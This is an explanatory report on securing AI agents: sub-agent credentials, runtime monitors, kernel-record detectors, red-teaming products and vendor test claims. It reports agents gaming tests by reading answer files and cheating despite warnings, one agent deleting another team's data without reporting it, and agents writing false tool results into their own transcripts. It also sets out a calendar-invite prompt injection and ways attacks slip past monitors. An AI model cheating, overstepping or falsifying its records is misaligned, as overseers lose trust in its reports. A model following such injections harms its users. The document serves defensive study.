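Some agents hand part of their work to a second agent, often called a sub-agent. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands*, DataTribe, an investor in security startups, estimates that roughly a quarter of deployed agents can start sub-agents and give them working credentials without any identity check, limit or record.

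Suppose the meeting assistant starts a sub-agent to summarise tomorrow's invites and gives it a copy of its own token. The sub-agent only needs to read text, but the token also lets it open files and send email. If the outsider's invite contains a planted instruction, the sub-agent can carry out the whole theft. The mail system logs the first agent's name, or the manager's, so investigators may not learn that a second agent existed.

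A safer design makes the first agent exchange its token for a weaker one. The sub-agent can then only read the invites, and only for two minutes. The new token lists the whole chain of manager, assistant and sub-agent. Each further exchange can remove permissions but never add any. Revoking the assistant's access should also stop every agent below it.

An attacker can still get around this restriction. The sub-agent can't send email, but it can copy the planted instruction into its summary, and the assistant that reads the summary may follow the instruction using its own, broader token. The design works only if the assistant treats the summary as untrusted text or also has no access to email.

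Current technology handles long chains of delegation poorly, especially between companies. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing tokens were designed for a few handovers within one organisation and don't adequately limit or verify access that agents keep passing on. Another proposal, IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), notes that no standard defines a tamper-proof record of which agent used whose credential, for what, and through which chain.

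### Standards are still in progress

Both proposals are drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts carry no official approval. By July 2026, several dozen drafts covered agent identity or delegation. In June, the IETF group responsible for OAuth formally took on the problem of agents acting for users.

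Most of the effort goes into adapting existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including OpenAI, Amazon and Okta, describes how to apply or extend standards such as OAuth instead of inventing new protocols. That should make adoption easier, since companies already use these standards for employees and ordinary programs.

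NIST published its concept paper in February 2026 and asked for comments until April. It plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and that the demonstration project was still at the planning stage in November. The concept paper limits the first project to agents inside an organisation and excludes unknown agents from outside.

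In September, NIST (2026) finalised related guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which apply to agents' tokens as well as people's. Its staff have also begun a series on agent identity, in which *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues for a strong identity foundation and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers design principles. So a vendor can truthfully claim to support OAuth or SPIFFE today, but claiming to meet "the NIST standard for agent identity" would be premature.

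### Learning the rules from normal behaviour

Writing access rules by hand takes a lot of work, because someone has to anticipate every file, address and sequence of steps an agent may need. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to learn the rules automatically. It records what an agent does during a trial period, then permits only similar behaviour. The paper assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial.

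AgentGuardian learns three kinds of limits:

- **The order of tool calls.** If the agent always listed a folder before reading a file, and only then searched the web, the system stores those steps as a graph. A call that doesn't follow a recorded path breaks the rules.
- **The inputs to each tool.** The system groups similar inputs, and a language model helps turn each group into a general pattern, such as text files in a certain folder.
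- **The circumstances.** These include the time of day, the amount of text and how long the task takes.

When the agent attempts a tool call, AgentGuardian compares it with all three. It can raise an alert, tell the model to change course or stop the agent.

The researchers tested it on two applications, one that researches topics and emails summaries and one that diagnoses computer problems. For each application, they used 60 harmless runs to learn the rules, then tested it on 40 other harmless runs and 10 bad ones.

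| | Research assistant | IT support | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad inputs caught | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Harmless runs wrongly blocked | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Harmless runs in which the agent itself made an error | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

The last row covers cases where the model invented a file name or chose an irrelevant tool. AgentGuardian caught all six, which is an advantage over a text filter. But 14 of the 80 harmless requests went wrong for the user.

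The test used only twenty bad inputs, so even for similar inputs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The published examples are also easy to spot. They include an email address with two @ signs, a research request for the year 2028 and an IT complaint that ends with an order to run a system command. None of them resembles the input of an attacker who studies the rules and stays within them.

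The quality of the rules depends heavily on the trial period. With 10 sample runs, the system produced patterns that accepted practically any text. With 60, the patterns were stricter, but rare legitimate requests could still fail to match them. The researchers say that one published rule for reading files limits the agent to two folders, but the pattern as printed also accepts any other path that ends in ".txt" and contains no spaces.

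Many companies may struggle to supply a clean record of normal behaviour. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, reports that 46% of security professionals surveyed by the security firm Abnormal AI said they couldn't establish a safe baseline for agents' activity. Abnormal has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells behavioural monitoring, but the difficulty is plausible. An agent that got a new tool last week has no history of using it, and a company that builds its baseline from the activity of an agent with too much access will record the excess as normal.

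### Did least privilege really cut incidents by that much?

Help Net Security reports that least privilege cut security incident rates from more than two thirds to below 20%. It attributes the figure to DataTribe's report on the second quarter of 2026 and calls the drop the largest risk reduction of any control measured. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Funding Surge Exposes Unmanaged Identity Risks* also attributes the figure to DataTribe and uses it to promote Kiteworks' own access controls. Neither article identifies an underlying survey.

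The claim probably comes from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), though nothing published confirms the link. Teleport, which sells access management, paid Eleven Market Research to interview 205 security leaders by telephone in December 2025, at organisations with at least 500 employees. Those whose AI systems had too much access reported an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that applied least privilege. These numbers fit the claim, but if the survey is the source, several details changed. Teleport asked about AI in a company's computing infrastructure, which includes much more than agents. It also compared two groups of companies at one time, so it did not measure whether any company's incident rate fell.

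The word "incident" needs care as well. Across the whole survey, 35% of respondents reported a confirmed incident and another 24% only suspected one. About 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same job would get. If those companies form the 76% group and the rest form the 17% group, the overall rate is

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%.

That nearly matches the 59% who had or suspected an incident, so the headline figures probably include suspected incidents. The least-privilege group would then contain only about 60 companies, and about ten of them reported an incident.

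A gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that restricting access caused the difference. Companies that use AI more heavily may give it more access and have more incidents because they have more systems that can go wrong. The survey results offer some support for this, since 84% of financial firms and 79% of software firms reported or suspected an incident, compared with 40% in retail. Incidents may also affect what companies report about access, because a company that investigates one may discover that its AI had too much access, while a company without one may never check and assume that its access is fine.

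Such comparisons can be misleading because they don't establish what caused the difference. In the same survey, companies that felt confident about their use of AI had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% among the others, but feeling less confident is unlikely to halve a company's incidents. To measure the effect of least privilege, researchers would need to restrict access for some randomly chosen agents, leave it unchanged for similar agents and count confirmed incidents in both groups.

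The tests of Progent, the research system that restricts tool calls, are better evidence that least privilege helps, because they measured a benefit directly. But the size of the benefit in real companies is unknown.

### A permitted action can still be wrong

How much these limits help against the calendar invite depends on what the company wants the assistant to do. If the assistant only prepares notes for the manager, the company can remove the assistant's access to email and the contracts folder, which stops the attack.

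Suppose the manager also wants the assistant to send documents to the people she is meeting. Even if the company allows email only to the meeting's participants, the attacker is one of them because he sent the invite. If the meeting is about a contract, the assistant also needs access to that contract. A request to send it to the attacker then passes every check: the assistant is registered, acts for the right person and uses an approved tool, and both the file and the recipient are allowed. A token that expires after ten minutes doesn't prevent the theft, which takes seconds.

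Learned rules have the same problem. Reading the calendar, opening a file and sending an email is the sequence the assistant follows on an ordinary day. AgentGuardian could reject a malformed address, but the harmless examples for its research assistant include a Gmail address. A rule that accepts such addresses could also accept the attacker's.

An access rule can stop the assistant from ever emailing a file from the legal department's folder, but it can't determine whether a particular participant should receive a particular contract, because that depends on what the manager asked for and why the assistant is sending it. The company can ban all such emails and lose a useful function, ask the manager to approve each one, or buy a product that tries to judge each email in context.

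## Checking and blocking an agent's actions as it works

Runtime protection checks each action before an agent takes it and can stop those that don't fit the task. In researchers' own tests, the best systems block most attacks while letting the agent finish most of its normal work. But each product monitors only part of an agent's activity, and a harmful action can look the same as a useful one.

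### How a product checks an action

Suppose a sales manager asks her AI assistant for notes on tomorrow's meetings, and an invite from an outsider contains an instruction to email him the contracts. A runtime security product could handle this in five steps.

1. It records the manager's request before the agent reads anything from outside, so the invite can't change the record of what she wanted.
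2. The model writes a tool call to send an email. The product receives the call, including the recipient and the attachment, before the mail system does.
3. The product compares the call with fixed rules, with the agent's usual behaviour or with the manager's request.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or asks a person to decide.
5. It logs the decision and waits for the next call.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic system that applies this loop to OpenClaw. (The startup Capsule Security has a different product with the same name, so the academic results don't apply to it.) Before the agent uses any tool, a language model uses the user's request to list the websites, files and commands that the task needs. The user can correct these lists. The company can add permanent bans that the user can't lift, such as a ban on opening files that contain passwords.

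ClawGuard then checks each part of a tool call separately and applies the strictest result. If any part is on a banned list, it blocks the call. If nothing is banned but some part is on no list, it asks the user, and blocks the call if the user doesn't answer in time. It allows the call only if every part is on a permitted list. In the manager's case, the rules might permit the calendar and ban email, so ClawGuard would block the call to send the contracts even if nobody recognises the sentence in the invite as an attack.

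### Four places to put the check

A product can run this loop only if it can see the tool call, which depends on where it sits.

| Place | What it sees | Whether it can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | Requests to models, applications and tools that cross the company's network | Yes, if it is inline | Actions within one computer, and transfers directly between cloud services |
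| Connection to the agent's platform | The agent's settings, tools and steps, as far as the platform shares them | Only where the platform allows it | Agents on other platforms |
| Software on the device | Local agents' tool calls, or the files and connections they use | Often | Agents that run in online services or on personal devices |
| Software inside or beside an application | The application's prompts, tool calls and database access | Yes | Agents in applications that the company can't modify |

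A gateway is good at finding agents that nobody registered. MSSP Alert reports that SurePath AI, part of F5's security platform, detects unapproved tools and agent activity without a separate connection to every application. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it can redirect network traffic or analyse it out of band (outside the traffic's path). Out-of-band analysis can't stop a request, so if an agent sends out a stolen contract, the alert comes after the contract has left. An inline gateway can stop the request, but it has to decrypt the traffic to see the attached contract.

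Software on the device can detect actions that never reach the network, though some tools detect more than others. Prempti, an open-source tool for coding agents, checks each tool call as the agent declares it. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) explains that if an agent writes a program and runs it, Prempti detects the command that starts the program but not what the program does next. Its makers therefore describe it as a complement to a sandbox. To detect more, they recommend Falco, which monitors the requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Those requests show which files a program opened and where it connected, but not what the user asked for.

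Because of these gaps, a customer should ask about coverage separately for each kind of agent it uses.

### Why F5 wants Zenity

F5 explained its purchase of Zenity largely by where each company's products sit. F5's products sit inline, between agents and the applications and models they call. In the calendar attack, they would receive a valid request to send an email with a contract attached. F5's product chief, Kunal Anand, wrote in a blog post that Otto quotes, "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action." To judge whether this request was wrong, F5's products would need a record that the manager asked only for notes.

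According to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026), Zenity finds a company's agents and records their settings, tools and data. An administrator can describe unwanted behaviour in ordinary language, and an AI assistant turns the description into rules. Zenity checks every action against these rules. If an action breaks one, Zenity blocks it or shuts down the agent, depending on how serious the breach is. It also logs the steps that led to the breach and the user session that started the agent.

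Rules in ordinary language are easy to write, but they can be vague. "Don't send contracts to outsiders" would also stop the assistant from sending one to the company's law firm. An administrator would need to test the resulting rule on past actions before letting it block new ones.

Zenity's main weakness is enforcement. It connects to the platforms that agents run on and can do only what each platform permits. If a platform can't hold an email until an outside product approves it, Zenity can report a theft by email but can't prevent it. According to Anand, F5 alone can enforce "without agent context", while Zenity can enforce "to the extent of its integrations."

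F5 plans to combine the two. Zenity would give F5's traffic controls data on what each agent normally does, and F5's traffic data would help train Zenity's models. The combined product would have to match each network request to the right agent and task, which is difficult if the assistant uses the manager's login. And if the assistant runs in one cloud service and sends the email through another, the request may never pass through F5's equipment. The deal had not closed by early December 2026, so nobody can yet test how well the combination works.

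### Rein's approach from inside the application

Rein Security, a startup that launched in January 2026, tries to combine the context of an agent's actions with the ability to block them. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* that the company's product runs as a sidecar, a small program beside the customer's application. The sidecar monitors the user's prompt, the agent's requests to other programs and the agent's database access, and learns what is normal for each agent.

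Rein's chief executive, Matan Bar-Efrat, told TFiR that there is a gap between gateways and tools that monitor the operating system. A gateway might detect a suspicious prompt but not show which database records the agent then read, while an operating system monitor might detect a database connection but not show which prompt led to it. The sidecar can connect the prompt to the database activity that followed.

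Rein also said in an interview with SecurityWeek that it can block access to only the resource under attack, without stopping the whole process or even the web request. For the meeting assistant, that could mean refusing to open the contracts folder while the agent continues preparing notes. This matters to a company whose agent serves thousands of customers at once, because shutting the agent down would cause an outage.

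Help Net Security's *Rein Security launches to provide protection inside application production environments* repeats the company's claim that its checks add less than a millisecond of delay. A large language model can't evaluate an action that quickly, so checks that fast must use rules or a much simpler model. Orbach (2026), in *Rein Security raises $25 million Series A*, reports that the product secures thousands of agents that carry out millions of actions. These figures show that customers use the product, but they don't measure how many attacks it stops or how often it blocks legitimate work.

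A competitor, Arcjet, also works inside the application but relies on explicit rules instead of learned behaviour. Developers put the checks in their own code or in the hooks that coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot provide for outside software to inspect an action. Explicit rules are consistent and staff can read them, but someone has to write them and update them whenever the agent gets a new task. Neither method covers an agent that another company runs, unless that company installs the product.

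### The cost in useful work

A defence can stop every attack by blocking everything the agent does, but then the agent cannot do its work. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 normal tasks and 560 attack cases in daily life, software development and shopping. The tasks are long, and some require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from other people. That makes them harder for a filter, which has to separate useful instructions from planted ones.

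ActGuard, the researchers' own system, predicts what the agent will do and looks more closely when the agent does something else. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools it may need next. If its next tool isn't among them, ActGuard searches the text the agent has read for passages related to the unexpected action. It then hides each passage *s* in turn and calculates

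score(*s*) = [*L*(chosen) − *L*₋ₛ(chosen)] − [*L*(expected) − *L*₋ₛ(expected)].

Here *L* is the log probability of a model choosing a tool given all the text, averaged over the tokens in the tool's name. *L*₋ₛ is the same figure with the passage hidden. A positive score means the passage pushed the model away from the expected tool and towards the unexpected one.

If the tool was expected, ActGuard instead checks where details such as a recipient's address came from. In both cases, a second language model reads the suspicious passages along with the user's request. If that model finds a planted instruction, ActGuard removes only that passage and has the agent choose its action again.

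The table compares ActGuard with other defences for an agent based on GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed during attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| Protect AI | Text filter | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | Text filter | 16.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Text filter | 45.0% | 19.6% | 35.5% |
| Progent | Limits on tools | 6.7% | 3.8% | 10.7% |
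| CaMeL | Limits on how data can move | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | Plan and permission checks | 18.3% | 19.1% | 3.6% |
| ActGuard | Check of each action | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |

With the Protect AI filter, the agent completed one normal task out of 60 instead of 28. The filter's low attack success rate is therefore almost worthless, since an agent that loses most of the text it reads can't do the attacker's work or anyone else's. (This was Protect AI's free 2024 classifier, not Palo Alto Networks' current product.)

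Progent did well in the earlier test of limits on tools, but here it blocked most of the normal work. A fixed set of permissions suits an agent whose needs are known at the start, but many of these tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something.

The agent completed 29 normal tasks with ActGuard and 28 without it, a difference too small to be meaningful. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ActGuard cut the attack success rate from 5.4% to zero but also reduced the share of normal tasks completed from 70% to 60%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage one successful attack could do.

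The baseline for Gemini 2.5 Flash looks unreliable. The agent completed 5% of normal tasks with no defence but 26.7% with either ActGuard or Prompt Guard 2. A filter that only removes text shouldn't help an agent complete five times as many tasks, so something else probably differed between the runs.

Wang and colleagues also tried two attacks aimed at ActGuard, one that repeated the planted instruction many times and one that told the second model to approve the text. Neither raised the success rate. But these were fixed attacks, much weaker than the automated searches that defeated text filters. Nobody outside the team has reported testing ActGuard.

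### Rules for each task

ClawGuard's test covered more recent models and included attacks through skills and MCP servers. Its developers ran five models in OpenClaw. Even without protection, the agents resisted at least 92.8% of attacks that planted text in web pages and documents. Malicious skills and tools worked much more often.

| Benchmark | Source of the attack | Attacks stopped without ClawGuard | Attacks stopped with ClawGuard |
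|---|---|---:|---:|
| SkillInject | Skills | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | MCP tool descriptions | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | MCP tools and their responses | 75.9% | 94.2% |

These are averages over the five models, which differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped 97.6% of the SkillInject attacks by itself, compared with 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. ClawGuard raised DeepSeek's figure to 77.4%, still below Claude's figure without it. One reason is that ClawGuard uses the agent's own model to write its rules, and a weaker model writes less precise ones.

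The researchers measured useful work on separate sets of web, operating-system and programming tasks. When ClawGuard rejected every action that needed approval, the agents kept 87.4% of their usual performance. With up to three approvals allowed per task, they kept 95.1%. Performance fell most on web tasks, to 78.5% of the usual level without approvals, because browsing leads agents to many sites that nobody listed in advance. The system used about 5% more tokens.

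The security results go with the 87.4% figure, not the 95.1% one, because ClawGuard denied every request for approval in the security tests. A company that lets people approve actions would get more work done, but some people would approve attacks, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many.

The researchers examined six SkillInject attacks that still got past ClawGuard with GPT-5.4, and none of them needed a clearly suspicious tool call. For example, a skill for reviewing websites contained a supposed company policy to give certain kinds of sites high scores. The agent used the right tools on the right files and produced a biased review. Rules about files, websites and commands can't catch this, because the harm is in what the review says.

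### What the operating system records

Some attacks leave little evidence in the agent's conversation but plenty in the operating system. A tampered tool may give the correct answer while its code copies a password file. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, by researchers at Amazon Web Services and the University of Georgia, tests whether the operating system's records help detect such attacks. The researchers ran an agent in 4,047 sessions, some with attacks and some without, and saved the conversation and the requests that the agent's tools made to the kernel.

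For 1,871 sessions involving MCP servers, they compared several detectors with Cisco's MCP scanner.

| Detector | What it reads | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cisco's scanner | The server's list of tools | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, given examples | Conversation and kernel records | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| TabPFN, a model for tables of data | Conversation and kernel records | 91.7% | 4.0% |
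| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | Conversation and kernel records | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | Kernel records only | 98.1% | 2.6% |

The scanner's task was much harder because 52 of the 82 malicious changes left the list of tools unchanged. The researchers also ran it without its language model, using only pattern rules. And they counted an alert as false when a malicious server's attack didn't take effect in that session, although a customer would want to know about such a server.

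Falco's default rules failed in the opposite way, by flagging harmless sessions too. When the researchers applied the rules they could to the kernel records, every session triggered at least one. The rules flag a program when it opens a command line, reads a system file that holds account information or writes a hidden temporary file. These events are unusual on a web server, but a coding agent does all three in ordinary work. A customer who follows the advice to pair Prempti with Falco therefore needs to rewrite the rules for agents first.

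The trained detectors are far better, but most of their alerts would still be false where attacks are rare. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, about one in 27 of the Llama detector's alerts would be real. The comparison also tested the detectors on the same kinds of attack they were trained on.

To test detectors on new kinds of attack, the researchers left one family of attacks out of training at a time. They then measured how often a detector gave an attack a higher score than a session without a successful attack. Guessing would score 0.5. Llama scored 0.922, but only 0.759 after the researchers hid network addresses and the names of temporary files and trained it again. Much of its success therefore depended on details that could look different at another company.

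Kernel records and the conversation help detectors catch different attacks. When a tool secretly copied data to a log, detectors averaged 0.976 with kernel records and 0.586 with the conversation. For planted references in retrieved documents, they scored 0.703 with kernel records and 0.906 with the conversation. Combining the two gave the best result for 11 of the 12 types of attack. However, the detectors judged each session after it ended. They could help a company investigate a theft or disable a tool, but the study doesn't show that they could stop the first theft.

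### Delay and approval fatigue

Careful checks take time. In Wang and colleagues' test, the average time per task rose from 53.5 seconds to 105.7 with ActGuard and 236.8 with DRIFT. An employee may not mind an extra minute for a report she reads the next morning, but a customer waiting for a support agent probably will. A company could run fast rules on every action and use a language model to check only those that could do serious damage, such as payments and emails to outsiders.

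The company also has to decide whether to allow or block actions when the check is unavailable. Allowing them lets the agents keep working, but without protection. Blocking them is safer, but a fault in the security product then stops every agent that depends on it.

Asking a person to approve an action solves some of the hard cases until the requests become routine. Suppose the manager gets 20 approval requests a day and one in 1,000 conceals an attack. She will see an attack about once every 50 working days, after roughly a thousand harmless requests, and by then she may no longer read them closely. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the burden of approving requests.

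ClawGuard reduces the number of questions by having the user confirm the rules once, at the start of a task. Approval screens are also more helpful when they show the actual recipient and file from the tool call, not just the agent's explanation.

### Normal behaviour keeps changing

An agent often departs from its expected path for good reasons. In tests without an attack, Wang and colleagues found that predictions of GPT-4o mini's next tool were correct 66% of the time, while plans for a whole task were correct only 10% of the time. A product that blocked every unexpected action would stop much legitimate work. ActGuard avoids this by examining unexpected actions more closely.

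Changing the agent's software can also make a detector perform worse. In the study of kernel records, TabPFN's score fell to 0.662 when the detectors were moved to a different agent, mainly because of temporary files. The first agent created some in every session, with or without an attack, while the second often created none. A customer that replaces its agent or installs a major update may therefore have to collect new examples of normal behaviour. Until then, it must either accept more false alarms or loosen the rules.

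### Judging intention from an incomplete record

A security product has to infer why an agent is acting from the records it can get. If it monitors one agent at a time, it can miss an attack that two agents carry out together. xaidr, a sensor that runs inside an agent's process, has this limit, as its makers acknowledge. For example, one agent might read a contract and pass a summary to another, which emails it to an outsider. Each agent's sensor would record only an ordinary action. Detecting the theft requires a central system that collects records from both agents and can link them to the same task.

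The records may also be wrong. Some of OpenAI's agents put false tool results into their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident, so a product needs evidence that the agent can't edit, such as the mail system's log or the kernel's records. Even accurate records of every action don't show whether the action was right. An attack that only changes the content a tool returns, such as the price of an item, leaves no distinctive trace in the conversation or the kernel records.

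ActGuard's instructions to its second model show how hard it is to block harmful actions without blocking legitimate ones. The model must treat an account number on a bill as a normal detail if the user asked the agent to pay the bill. The agent couldn't pay anyone new without this exception, but the exception would probably also let a forged bill through, because the tool, the task and the source of the number all look right. To catch the forgery, the product would have to compare the number with the supplier's details in the company's own accounts, which it can do only if someone has given it access to them and specified which record to trust.

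## Testing agents, and testing the products that protect them

Red-teaming can prove that an attack works on a company's agent, but not that every attack will fail. Tests of protective products have the same limit, and vendors often pay for them. The same product can look nearly perfect in one test and poor in another, depending on who chose the attacks.

### How a red-teaming product works

For the assistant that prepares a sales manager's meetings, a test with a red-teaming product could go as follows.

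1. The company describes the agent, including its purpose, its tools and what it must never do, such as email a contract to an outsider.
2. The product generates attacks, for example a few hundred calendar invites with hidden instructions.
3. It puts each invite into a test calendar, gives the agent a folder of fake contracts and asks it to prepare the meetings. It runs each test several times.
4. It decides whether each attack succeeded.
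5. It reports the successful attacks, so the company can fix the weakness and test again.

Products differ in where their attacks come from. Promptfoo, an open-source tool with a paid version for companies, uses a language model to write them. The user chooses which failures to look for, such as leaking personal data, and the tool writes messages meant to cause each one. It can then disguise a message by encoding or translating it, or spread the attack over several turns of a conversation. These tests are cheap enough to repeat whenever the agent changes.

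The security startup Gray Swan collects many of its attacks from people who enter its public contests for cash prizes. In a 2025 contest run with the UK government's AI Security Institute, contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave as agents (Gray Swan, 2025). About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800, less than $3 per successful attack. Contestants may think of pretexts that a program would miss, but few companies could attract thousands of people to test a single meeting assistant.

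### How to tell whether an attack worked

A tester can check for some failures directly in the test system, for example by seeing whether the fake contract reached the attacker's address. Other failures, such as a biased report, are harder to check, so a tester can have a language model read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions and judge what happened. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such a monitor, which looks for agents that cheat on tests. The institute's staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms and compared its verdicts with cases of cheating they had found by hand. It can still miss cases, so they treat its counts as minimums.

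Checking only the final result can overstate what an agent is able to do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by Dreadnode, a startup that develops tools for testing AI in offensive security. The company gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. With the standard instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's own files, so the models solved only 26.1% of the exercises without cheating.

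Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not stop it. The strictest instructions listed the banned behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings than without them.

If a red-team attack on the meeting assistant fails, the assistant may have resisted it, or the tester may have forgotten to put any contracts in the folder. A customer can't tell which happened from a report that gives only a score, and should ask for the records of individual runs.

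### What a customer receives

The useful part of a report is the list of attacks that worked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company used such a list. In auto mode, a classifier, instead of the user, checks each action the coding agent tries to take. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and advice on how to stop them.

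Anthropic changed the classifier mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never received. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The second set matters because a developer can always block the particular attacks in a report. If the retest had used the same attacks, the results would have looked better but Anthropic would have learned less. A customer of any red-teaming product can likewise ask the vendor to hold back some attacks until after the repairs.

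### What a pass means

Suppose a tester sends the meeting assistant 300 poisoned invites and none of them works. If each had an independent chance *q* of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be

(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰.

At *q* = 1% this is about 5%. The test is therefore good evidence that the success rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, if all *n* attacks in a test fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

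Running one invite ten times gives less information than running ten different invites, because the runs aren't independent. More importantly, the calculation covers only invites like those in the test, so a perfect score on 300 crude invites gives no upper bound on how often a carefully written one will work.

An attacker who keeps trying can still break a model that rarely fails. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, gives results from a contest in November 2026. The hardest model to break failed in 0.3% of attempts and the easiest in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six tries for an even chance of breaking the easiest model and about 230 for the hardest. A program that sends messages automatically could easily make 230 attempts.

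### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

The tracker, which launched on December 1, 2026, also covers harm that involves no attacker. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

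OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the developer doesn't reliably predict a model's rate, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

These rates are averages over the 25 scenarios, so they can hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would also score 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating much more often than the score suggests. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for buyers to check how closely the items match their own tasks.

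Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, repeats the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because it began with agents trying to cheat on a test. But the benchmark measures only ordinary tasks, so it can't show how often a model with a low cheating rate would do something more serious.

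The tracker is most useful to buyers for choosing a model, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to matter despite these doubts. It is much less useful for judging security products. Gray Swan also has a stake in that market. The tracker includes results for an Nvidia model under the label Cygnet, the name of Gray Swan's own protected models.

### Who paid and who chose the attacks

A company that wants to know whether a protective product works usually starts with the vendor's figures. F5's figures for its text filter, AI Guardrails, are among the most impressive. F5 (2026) reports that it blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%. F5 engaged the testing laboratory SecureIQLab for this assessment and says that F5 itself had no part in designing or running the tests.

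That is better than a test by F5's own staff, but F5 was still the client, and a client can decide which results to advertise. F5's announcement also gives no false positive rate for this test, which matters because a filter that blocked every message would have scored 100%.

At the same time, F5 announced a second SecureIQLab test, in which the filter worked alongside F5's protection for ordinary websites. The test used about 2,000 attacks and harmless messages. The website protection alone stopped 19% of attacks on language models, and adding the filter raised this to 97%. This comparison is useful because it measures what the filter adds to a product the customer may already own.

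In the second test, F5's products blocked 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% in the first, so the share that got through was more than seven times as high. The same laboratory tested the same filter both times, so much of the difference probably comes from the choice of attacks and the surrounding set-up.

The comparison that ranked DKnownAI Guard ahead of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Lakera's filters was closer to a self-assessment than an independent test. Li and colleagues, who ran it, all work at Beijing Caizhi Tech. They call the other three filters "competing products" and cite their own earlier paper on DeepKnown-Guard, a proprietary model. They also chose the eight collections of attacks, relabelled all 1,018 sampled texts by hand, and decided what counted as a detection for each product, all of which could affect the ranking.

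Their filter's lead was small enough for those decisions to matter. It caught only ten more of the 852 malicious texts than Lakera Guard and wrongly flagged one fewer harmless text than Amazon's filter, so a few different labels could have changed the ranking, even if everyone involved was careful and honest.

Testers who don't sell filters can still have an interest in the results. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks defeated all 12 defences they tried, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those companies gain if customers rely on well-trained models instead of separate filters, although the attacks also defeated Google's own commercial filter and defences that work by training the model.

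| Test | Who paid or ran it | Who chose the attacks | Main result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5's filter, 19,679 attacks | F5 engaged SecureIQLab | SecureIQLab | 98.36% blocked | Not in F5's announcement |
| DKnownAI Guard and three rivals | Beijing Caizhi Tech's staff | The same staff | 96.5% caught, first place | 9.6% |
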